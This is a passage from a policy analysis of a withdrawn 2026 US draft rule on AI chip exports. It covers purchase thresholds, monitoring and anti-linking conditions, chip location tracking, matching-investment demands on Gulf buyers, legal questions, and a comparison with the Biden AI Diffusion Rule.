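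BIS would also have had to define "company". Nscale planned to supply the Narvik chips through a joint venture with the Norwegian company Aker, and BIS could have attributed those chips to the venture, to Nscale or to both. If BIS had treated subsidiaries as separate companies, a buyer of 250,000 chips could have stayed below the threshold by dividing them between two subsidiaries.

The reports also don't make clear what officials would have counted. They variously mention purchases, exports, installations and chips owned. If the lowest limit applied to each purchase, an institute could have bought 800 chips in March and 800 more in September and stayed in the lowest tier both times. If it applied to ownership, the second order would have brought the total to 1,600 and required preclearance. If it applied to installations, the tier would have depended on whether the second 800 chips went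 into the same building.

### Thresholds measured in GB300s

Bloomberg's account measures purchases in Nvidia GB300s, but buyers also use other chips, and Nvidia keeps releasing faster ones. The draft probably converted other chips into GB300 equivalents instead of counting every chip as one. Commerce had already used "the equivalent of" in its approvals for G42 and Humain, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explained the limit as computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. Fudan University also read the draft's lowest tier as covering chips with equivalent computing capacity, though it relied on press reports.

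The measure used to convert other chips into GB300s could have decided a buyer's tier. By TPP, which uses a GB300-generation GPU's 4-bit speed, 3,000 H100s equal about 790 GB300s and would have been in the lowest tier. By 8-bit speed, the same 3,000 chips equal about 1,190 and would have needed preclearance. A data centre operator that still trains models with 8-bit numbers could reasonably have thought the second measure described its hardware better, but preferred the first because it avoided preclearance.

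The unit used for the thresholds is slightly ambiguous because a GB300 superchip contains two GPUs. TrendForce and Capacity both refer to GB300 GPUs, so the thresholds probably counted single GPUs. If the draft had meant superchips, every limit would have been twice as high.

The results of the two methods would have diverged as chips improved. NVIDIA lists the GB300 rack system at 1.5 times the dense 4-bit performance of its predecessor, the GB200. If the next model brought the same gain, counting chips would have let a company own 200,000 of the new chips, with the computing power of 300,000 GB300s, before its government had to take part. Converting them to GB300 equivalents would have lowered that limit to about 133,000 chips.

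Converting chip counts to GB300 equivalents would have kept the limit on computing power constant but made it stricter for ordinary buyers, whose needs tend to grow as chips improve. If the institute with 800 GPUs had replaced them with 800 of the faster chips, it would have owned the equivalent of 1,200 GB300s and needed preclearance, although it still had only 12 racks. BIS could have avoided this by raising the thresholds from time to time, but the press reports do not mention a schedule for doing so.

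## What would buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips have had to accept?

According to the document Alper and Nellis saw, a buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided the licence requirement on two conditions. The exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, would have had to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have had to agree to use software that prevented anyone from linking them to other chips to form a cluster.

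Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, a summary of Bloomberg's account, mentions "limited exemptions" for purchases of this size but does not mention either condition. No report described the software or named a product that met the condition, so how it would have worked can only be inferred from the hardware and similar tools.

### Why small purchases might have needed conditions

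The anti-linking condition was probably meant to stop buyers from combining many small exempt purchases into a large cluster that no official had reviewed, though the press reports give no reason for it. Sixty companies with the same hidden owner, each buying just under 1,000 GB300-generation GPUs, would have had almost 60,000 in total, enough to train a very large model if they were linked. A single company that openly ordered that many would have needed preclearance.

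Monitoring might have revealed that someone was gathering the chips in one place, but perhaps only after they had done so. Software to stop the chips from being linked together would have made the gathered chips much less useful for training a frontier model.

It would have done little to limit uses that don't need a large cluster. A trained model often runs on a single rack or less, so sixty separate installations could answer users' questions or analyse surveillance footage about as well as one big data centre.

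### How chips are linked

In a GB300 rack, cables and switch chips connect each of the 72 GPUs to all the others, so they can work almost as one large processor. Data for other racks goes through network adapters and a separate set of switches. Each GPU's connection to the outside carries 0.1 terabytes a second in each direction, and its links inside the rack are about nine times as fast.

Training a large model uses both kinds of link. Engineers typically spread one copy of the model over a group of GPUs, give other groups their own copies, and feed each copy different data. After every step, the copies have to combine their corrections. For a model with a trillion weights and a 16-bit correction for each, that is 2 terabytes of data. A rack using all 72 of its outside connections can send this in about 0.3 seconds. An internet line of 10 gigabits a second would need 27 minutes, and over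 100,000 training steps the transfers alone would take five years. Researchers have developed methods that exchange corrections much less often, which makes distance less of a barrier than in this example, but a fast network is still a big advantage.

A limit therefore fits most naturally in the network between racks, because every cluster of more than 72 of these GPUs depends on it. Software in the network adapters could accept connections only from machines on an approved list. It could also cap outside connections at a speed that is fast enough for answering users but too slow for training. Within a rack, the software that controls the switch chips could divide the 72 GPUs into smaller groups, though this would matter only if officials worried about clusters that small.

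How well such a limit works depends on who controls the software. A server's owner can usually change its ordinary programs. Firmware, the software built into a chip or adapter, is harder to alter if the device accepts only versions with the manufacturer's digital signature. The word "software" in Reuters' account could mean either.

It is also unclear how much linking the draft would have allowed. Taken literally, a ban on linking chips into a cluster would rule out Nvidia's GB300 rack, which comes with 72 GPUs already linked, so some linking must have been acceptable. If the software had only blocked links to outside chips, the research institute with 800 GPUs could have joined them all into one cluster and performed 10^26 operations in 290 days at full speed. If it had blocked all traffic between racks, the institute would have had twelve separate machines, and a full rack working alone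 would have needed almost nine years for the same work. Alper and Nellis write of links to "other chips", which favours the looser reading.

Even under the looser version, someone would have had to add a new chip to the approved list whenever the institute replaced a failed GPU. If that was the manufacturer's job, the institute would have depended on the manufacturer for as long as it used the machines.

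### What monitoring could have meant

Monitoring could be anything from an annual form to a constant stream of data. For example, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft of a bill on tracking exported AI chips, lists on-site audits or inventories, certifications by American companies that they still control their chips, and "ping-based" location checks. Manufacturers can also collect telemetry, the readings a machine automatically sends about its own operation.

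| Method | What the exporter could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the buyer | What the buyer declares | False statements; changes between reports |
| Site visits and inventories | Which chips are in the building, and how the cables connect them | Changes between visits |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it; which chips it works with |
| Telemetry | Temperature, power use, perhaps network traffic | Chips that are offline; the purpose of the work |

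A ping-based check estimates how far a chip is from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected the method to identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*.

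CSET estimates the location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from the news site Tech Times. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so even small delays in network equipment can distort the result. This is accurate enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not two nearby data centres.

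Location checks would have left a serious gap in enforcing the draft. They could have supported the monitoring condition by showing that chips had left the country, but they could not have shown whether two neighbouring installations of 900 chips had become one cluster of 1,800. To find that out, officials would have needed network data, a visit or reliable anti-linking software. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not have detected a foreign customer renting it over the internet.

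### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already had a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, when Commerce sent the draft to the White House. It had announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to track the performance of their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

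In May 2026 Nvidia described three uses for its Fleet Intelligence tool: mapping a customer's GPUs worldwide, monitoring their health, and cryptographically checking their integrity. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about a sixth of the number that Humain alone planned to buy. None of these uses limits which chips can work together, so the tool might have helped an exporter meet the monitoring condition but, as described, would not have met the condition against linking chips.

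On 30 November 2026, months after Commerce withdrew the draft, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool will let them verify the location and identity of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. The system uses server telemetry and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

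Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The tool relies on attestation, in which a chip sends a cryptographically signed report about itself. Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, so an institute with 800 older H100s could not use the tool. According to Voltgrid, Tech Times also warned that an opponent with enough money and skill might fake a chip's location.

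### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on its own monitoring requirement since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill predates the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but both address location verification. Supporters say in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement that the bill carries out the plan's recommendations. The committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

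The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose the mechanism, and on-site audits alone might be enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill describes audits only as "periodic", and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice so that nobody can move chips in time. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and it would have applied equally to visits under the March draft. A later version, which Huizenga (2026) offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms that includes public consultation.

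On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. It would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, whereas the March draft reportedly made monitoring a condition for exempting small purchases. The mechanisms listed in the Act do not include software to stop chips being linked together.

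### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that they could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, Newsroom America reports.

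Others agree with Foster that the technology is feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of what was needed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s. It also argues that adding location would need little technical change because chips already send out data on temperature and power use. The trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because only wide deployment could provide that proof.

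Nvidia's decision to require its own tool has weakened the claim that location checks are infeasible. Prototypes cannot show how often the checks would fail or wrongly flag an honest customer. There is much less evidence about anti-linking software, because the public argument has been almost entirely about location. Fleet Intelligence is free to customers, but the press reports on the draft gave no cost estimate for software that controls a buyer's network.

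### Objections to the conditions

On 5 March 2026 a small buyer in most countries needed neither a licence nor special software, so either option in the draft would have added work. A buyer who disliked the software could have applied for a licence under the simple review, but this would help only if BIS decided quickly. According to Martin, Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, made a similar complaint about the November rule, saying that "honest customers" who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Yet he also said that his company would readily promise to install Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval. Vendors may therefore accept monitoring in exchange for faster sales, while a university with 16 GPUs and no compliance staff could find the same obligations much harder to meet.

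The monitoring condition would also have given Nvidia a conflict of interest, because it would have had to monitor customers whose next orders it wanted. It might also have learned when they were training models and on what scale. One argument for the condition is that a manufacturer knows its hardware better than any official does, and BIS already relies on exporters' certifications in the January rule on sales to China. Government audits could reduce the conflict of interest, but they would not stop a seller from setting stricter rules of its own. Nvidia reportedly did this in autumn 2026, when it told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business".

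Foreign buyers might distrust hardware that an American company monitors remotely. Some technology policy experts have warned that requiring location tracking could push trading partners towards chips without it, according to Export Compliance Daily. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that companies backing the Chip Security Act disputed, in a June 2026 letter, that it would hurt American sales abroad. The bill's proponents argue that tracking would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because US officials would worry less about where the chips went next.

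CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the bill that tried to address the fear of remote control. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed telemetry and slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. But buyers have some reason to think that monitoring could lead to stricter controls, because Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

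Anti-linking software would have been more intrusive than a location check because it would have restricted what a lawful owner could do with chips in the right country. A faulty update could also have disconnected a hospital's or university's machines from one another. A foreign government that already worried about dependence on American technology might have preferred to apply for an ordinary licence.

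## What would the largest buyers have had to invest in the United States?

According to press reports, the March draft called for buyers of more than 200,000 chips to make "matching" investments in American AI but set no ratio. A buyer planning a $10 billion data centre abroad could not have known whether it would have to invest $10 billion in the United States or $1 billion. Officials would presumably have negotiated the amount case by case.

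The reports also disagree about who would have invested. Alper and Nellis wrote that "foreign nations" would invest in American AI data centres, with security guarantees as a possible alternative. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* put the obligation on the companies operating the clusters. If governments had been responsible, a Gulf monarchy could have told its state-owned funds to invest. The French government has much less control over French investors, and might have had to spend public money in the United States so that a private French company could buy chips.

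The likely model was the pair of Middle East agreements that Commerce cited on 5 March, in which the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to invest in the United States.

### The Emirati deal

In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. On 15 May, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments signed an AI agreement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emirates committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the Emirates. They also promised strong protections against diversion. Also on 15 May, the Commerce Department (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and said the Emirati company G42 would lead a group investing in AI infrastructure in several countries,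 including the United States.

In return, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report. An earlier plan had set the limit at about 100,000 a year, and some officials felt that the United States got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China-related security issues.

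Bloomberg also reported that the Emirates would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips shipped to them. This differs from the obligation the White House announced and is probably much lighter, because a data centre as powerful as its Emirati counterpart needs as many chips, plus a building, a power supply and cooling. At the price in KFGO's report, 500,000 chips would cost about $14 billion. Ten years of shipments at 500,000 a year would therefore require about $140 billion of matching investment, a tenth of what the Emirates had already pledged.

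The licences took months. In early October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tied them to pending Emirati investments, according to investingLive's *Nvidia's U.A.E. chip deal stalls* (2025). Worries about the UAE's ties to China added to the delay, which frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks.

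American companies got their licences first. Microsoft said Commerce had approved its licences in September, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). On 10 October Bloomberg reported approvals worth several billion dollars for Oracle and other American companies with projects in the Emirates. A US official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans for a "reciprocal amount" of investment, but would not say how much either the exports or the investment was worth. G42 waited until 19 November for approval to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its yearly share in the original plan. The Emirati ambassador confirmed delivery of a first batch of Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the agreement, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

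The security side of the deal predated the investment side. During the Biden administration, G42 promised to cut its ties with Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in 2024. As part of that partnership, the companies worked out an agreement on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection in consultation with both governments. G42 is now also testing a system that uses cryptography to track work on its clusters so that American officials can check who is using the chips, which would reveal far more than a location check. But Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system voluntary, so it is weak evidence of what the March draft would have required from others.

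In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates into a group of close partners. G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The change doesn't cover every Emirati buyer, because the rule names the parties that qualify (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026).

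BIS justified the change partly by the Emirates' help against Iran and partly by their direct investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. The White House had put that investment at $35 billion for 2023. Such an increase in three years is hard to believe unless the newer figure includes pledges or other kinds of holdings. In October 2026 the Emirati ambassador said the $1.4 trillion plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but did not disclose the targets or an itemised total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Emirates have made any of the matching investment. Because G42 no longer needs a licence, the US government has also given up its simplest way of enforcing the bargain, which was to withhold one.

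### The Saudi deal

Less is known about the Saudi terms. The White House valued the deals it secured in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 at $600 billion. About six months later, Commerce approved chip sales to Humain and G42 on the same day. The Saudi and UAE agreements both include terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but Bloomberg's sources would not describe the security conditions on the two approvals (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

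Tom's Hardware states that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates reportedly had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States. Bloomberg reported a one-to-one match only for the Emirates, and only for chip shipments, not all infrastructure spending. The Saudi ratio is best treated as unconfirmed.

### What matching would have cost

The same Tom's Hardware article claims that the March draft would effectively have made AI chips twice as expensive for foreign buyers, because they would have had to match each dollar spent at home with a dollar invested in the United States. But buyers would still own their investments, so the real cost would be what they lost by not putting the money to its next-best use.

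The chips for the state-backed company's data centre in the earlier example, 250,000 GB300-generation GPUs, would cost about $7 billion at KFGO's price. The whole project would cost $29 billion at the rate in Nscale's contract with Microsoft, but that rate includes running the service, so $25 billion is a reasonable guess for building and equipping the site.

Suppose also that the company could earn 10 per cent a year on its money elsewhere but only 7 per cent on the American investment, and that it gets its capital back after ten years. The cost in today's money is then:

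cost = amount invested × (10% − 7%) × 6.14

The factor 6.14 is the present value of one dollar a year for ten years, discounted at 10 per cent. In the table, a ratio of 1:4 means one dollar spent in the United States for every four abroad.

| What the investment matches | Ratio | Amount invested | Cost to the buyer | Cost relative to the chips | Cost relative to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
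| The chips | 1:4 | $1.8 billion | $0.3 billion | 5% | 1% |
| The chips | 1:1 | $7 billion | $1.3 billion | 18% | 5% |
| The whole project | 1:4 | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | 16% | 5% |
| The whole project | 1:1 | $25 billion | $4.6 billion | 65% | 18% |

The amount a buyer would have had to invest depends on the ratio and on what the investment has to match, and the press reports on the draft specify neither. Matching the chips at 1:1 would cost about as much as matching the whole project at 1:4.

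On these assumptions, none of the four versions doubles the price of the chips. The harshest, matching the whole project, would do so if the American investment returned about 5.4 per cent instead of 7, because it would then cost $7 billion, as much as the chips. For the cost of the entire project to double, the company would have to lose all of its $25 billion. If it had wanted a data centre in the United States anyway, the condition would cost it almost nothing.

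The claim is closer to the truth about cash. If the company had to match the whole project 1:1, it would have to raise $50 billion instead of $25 billion. A Gulf wealth fund might manage that, but a cloud company in India or Brazil might not find lenders even if both data centres were likely to be profitable. The condition would then have limited who could buy, based more on wealth than on trustworthiness.

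### The case for requiring investment

Supporters of the Gulf model want foreign money for American data centres. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises the networking company Cisco, argues that the United States needs partners with plenty of capital and energy who will "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. The UAE Embassy quotes him on its website, and Cisco is involved in the Abu Dhabi campus, so the embassy and Cisco both have an interest in the argument. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals for G42 and Humain as a useful regulatory precedent.

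How much the investment helps depends on whether investors would have made it anyway and on what is holding construction back. For example, if a site in Ohio is waiting for a grid connection, another billion dollars from Abu Dhabi won't speed it up much.

A better argument for the condition is that it could keep computing power under American law. Officials can inspect a data centre in Texas without asking another government, and American courts can order its owner to hand over records. If every very large foreign project came with an equally powerful American one, exports on that scale could not shift the balance of computing power abroad. This works only if buyers have to match computing power, as in the White House's description of the Emirati deal. If the company with 250,000 GPUs had to match only the $7 billion it spent on chips, that sum would pay for an American site with about 70,000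 GPUs.

Investment might also give a foreign buyer something to lose. A company with $25 billion of assets in the United States has a strong reason not to let its chips reach China, because American authorities could go after those assets. But none of the press reports gives this as a reason for the condition, and a fine or a deposit would be a more direct deterrent.

### Chip controls as trade leverage

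Investing in the United States does not by itself make the exported chips safer. Officials should refuse a sale if they believe the buyer will pass chips on to China, however much it invests, and it's not obvious why security requires any investment from a buyer they trust. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft's worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration would use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

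Allies had reason to take this seriously. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and "export restrictions on our highly protected technology and chips" against countries that had digital taxes or digital market regulations. He said these measures discriminated against American technology companies (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). He named no countries, but Britain, France, Italy and Spain all had such taxes. Canada had dropped its own in June to secure a better trade deal, while the European Commission insisted that its digital regulations were "not on the table".

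At that time most sales to those European countries needed no licence in practice, so Washington would have had to impose or revive a restriction to carry out the threat. Under the March draft, it could have carried out the threat by leaving applications unanswered, and a French company would have found it hard to prove that a tax was the reason for the delay.

The Emirati deal suggests how such bargaining might have gone. The Emirates had signed an agreement and pledged $1.4 trillion, but still waited months while American officials asked for firmer investment plans. A country that depended on American chips for its hospitals or universities would have been in a weaker position and could have faced new demands with each large order.

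Such deals also raise suspicions about what else officials are weighing. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain the July rule on the Emirates. She cited press reports that companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, had invested about half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and that Commerce staff had warned against the rule. The timing doesn't prove that the investment influenced the decision, but a published test that applied equally to every country would make such influence easier to rule out.

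Defenders of the condition can reply that export controls have always served foreign policy as well as security, and that access to scarce technology is reasonable to bargain over. The Gulf governments accepted the terms, and in the administration's view the deals also kept Chinese suppliers out. But bargaining is easier to defend when Washington might otherwise refuse a country chips altogether, and the Netherlands or Japan would have been asked to invest in return for access they already had.

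### Would the condition have been legal?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Secretary attach conditions to licences for foreigners as well as Americans, and suspend or revoke those licences. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), does not list the permitted conditions. But the government may use the controls only "to the extent necessary" to restrict exports that would harm national security by strengthening another country's military, to advance foreign policy significantly, or to meet international obligations.

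Officials could have argued that the condition served foreign policy, American leadership in technology and a stronger defence industry, which the Act lists among its aims. Opponents could have answered that raising capital for data centres isn't "necessary" to restrict anything. They could also have cited a clause that allows the government to use its powers only to further all the Act's objectives, including coordination with other countries' export controls.

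The Act also bans any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The debate about this ban has mostly concerned China. In August 2025, Trump demanded 15 per cent of the revenue from certain chip sales there, and several former officials then cited the ban in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a share of sales revenue is plainly a fee, and that collecting the later 25 per cent charge as an import tariff doesn't change this. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), considers the tariff's legality debatable and found no court decision that interprets the ban.

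In both China arrangements, the money goes to the US government. With a matching investment, the government would receive nothing and the buyer would keep the asset, so "fee" is a poor description. It would be more accurate if the buyer had to put its money into a government-run fund or give the Treasury part of the profits. The ban does not specify who must pay, so Washington could not have avoided it just by asking the foreign buyer to pay instead of Nvidia.

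The Constitution's ban on taxing exports raises a similar question. The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on services closely tied to exporting, such as insurance for shipments, but a private investment is not a tax in any ordinary sense. Dong notes that it is also unsettled whether the ban covers goods that never pass through the United States. Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan.

An investment condition is therefore easier to defend legally than a revenue share, and would also be harder to challenge in court. The Act rules out the usual form of judicial review for BIS's decisions. According to Dong, courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and mandatory prohibition, but plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS couldn't identify one. Dong believes the fee ban is such a prohibition when the government takes a share of revenue. To apply the ban to an investment,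 a court would first have to accept a disputed reading of "fee".

A legal challenge would also need someone willing to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that chip companies may not want to challenge the China charge, because the government could respond by refusing their licences. Buyers that had invested and received their chips would have had the same reason not to sue. A company that officials turned down for refusing to invest would have had less to lose, and a published rule might have helped its case. The March draft would have put the demand for investment into the regulations, whereas the revenue-sharing deal with the chip companies was not written into their licences, according to a BIS official in 2025.

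## How did the draft differ from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule and the March draft both made licences the default requirement for exporting AI chips to any country, but they differed mainly in who could avoid applying for one. Under the Biden rule, this depended first on where a company had its headquarters, while under the draft it depended mostly on how many chips the company wanted. The draft would therefore have been stricter for buyers in allied countries, but it might have let the largest buyers elsewhere, such as those in the Gulf, buy far more chips.

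### Aims and dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule had formally taken effect two days earlier, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements for storing AI models. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the new requirements just before they were due to start, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. The requirements stayed in the regulations until the November rule, which restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

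Earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other embargoed countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with large clusters anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule with much the same concerns about weapons and surveillance as before, but also argued that even a trustworthy company in an allied country might have an advanced model stolen. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

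BIS did not want to restrict exports too much, because it hoped foreign companies would benefit from AI and thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It therefore tried to keep the largest clusters in low-risk countries and the most advanced American models in secure storage, and placed no new restrictions on using those models over the internet.

### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

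How the licence requirement affected a buyer depended on which of three groups, usually called tiers, its country belonged to:

- The first group was the United States and 18 allies and partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.
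- The third was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, 22 of them in the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. For these, the existing presumption of denial stayed in place.
- The second was everyone else, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states.

Under the Diffusion Rule, allied companies faced "virtually no restriction", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which required the buyer to sign a one-time certificate. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP,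 or about 16,000 H100s.

The exception depended on the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company as well as its location. For example, a data centre in Germany qualified if it belonged to a German company but not if it belonged to a Malaysian one.

### Small orders and country caps

Buyers in the middle group could also avoid a licence for small orders. A second exception, Low Processing Performance, allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The supplier had to sell directly to the buyer and obtain a certificate that the buyer was within its limit. It also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. According to Tom's Hardware, these small orders did not count towards the national limits. Another exception let private companies receive chips for product development, manufacturing or storage, so that the rule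 would not disrupt supply chains.

For larger orders, a company in the middle group had to apply for a licence, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap. The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. Once BIS had licensed that much, it would refuse further applications. A country could raise its cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP if its government gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. As of 25 February 2025, the official list of countries that had done so was empty.

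The caps did not vary with a country's size, so India had the same cap of 50,000 H100s as Luxembourg. They were also small by the standards of 2026. Nscale planned to install 12,600 GB300s at its site in Portugal. An order of that size from a Portuguese company would have used 756 million TPP, or 96 per cent of Portugal's three-year cap.

### Validated end users and American cloud companies

Data centre operators could get more chips by becoming validated end users, meaning companies vetted in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security created two versions of this status.

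A national validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group. It could install chips up to a limit that applied per company and per country and rose over time:

| Period | Limit in TPP | H100s | GB300-generation GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 31,700 |
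| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 84,400 |

BIS chose these limits to keep the operators' clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Several validated companies could build in the same country, and their chips did not count towards that country's cap.

Universal validated end users had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies. They needed only one authorisation to build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, though they had to tell BIS about each new site 180 days before chips arrived. They could place at most 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

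The Diffusion Rule's percentage limits favoured companies that were already large. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million GB300s could have put 7 per cent of them, or 70,000, in Malaysia in early 2026, more than twice the limit for a vetted Malaysian company. Alper and Nellis describe the result as routing most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. A smaller company from an allied country could have used the same percentage limit, but it would have allowed fewer chips. If Nscale had owned only the 191,600 GB300s it announced in October 2025, its Portuguese site would have held 6.6 per cent of them, just under the limit.

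No press report mentions a similar route for American companies in the March draft. The draft may have contained one, since Bloomberg reported exemptions for some buyers without naming them all. If it did not, Microsoft would have needed preclearance for a large site in Malaysia or Germany, as a local competitor would.

### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of model weights, which no earlier US export rule had done. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards. Weights are also easy to copy, and BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model and that further copies would be hard to stop.

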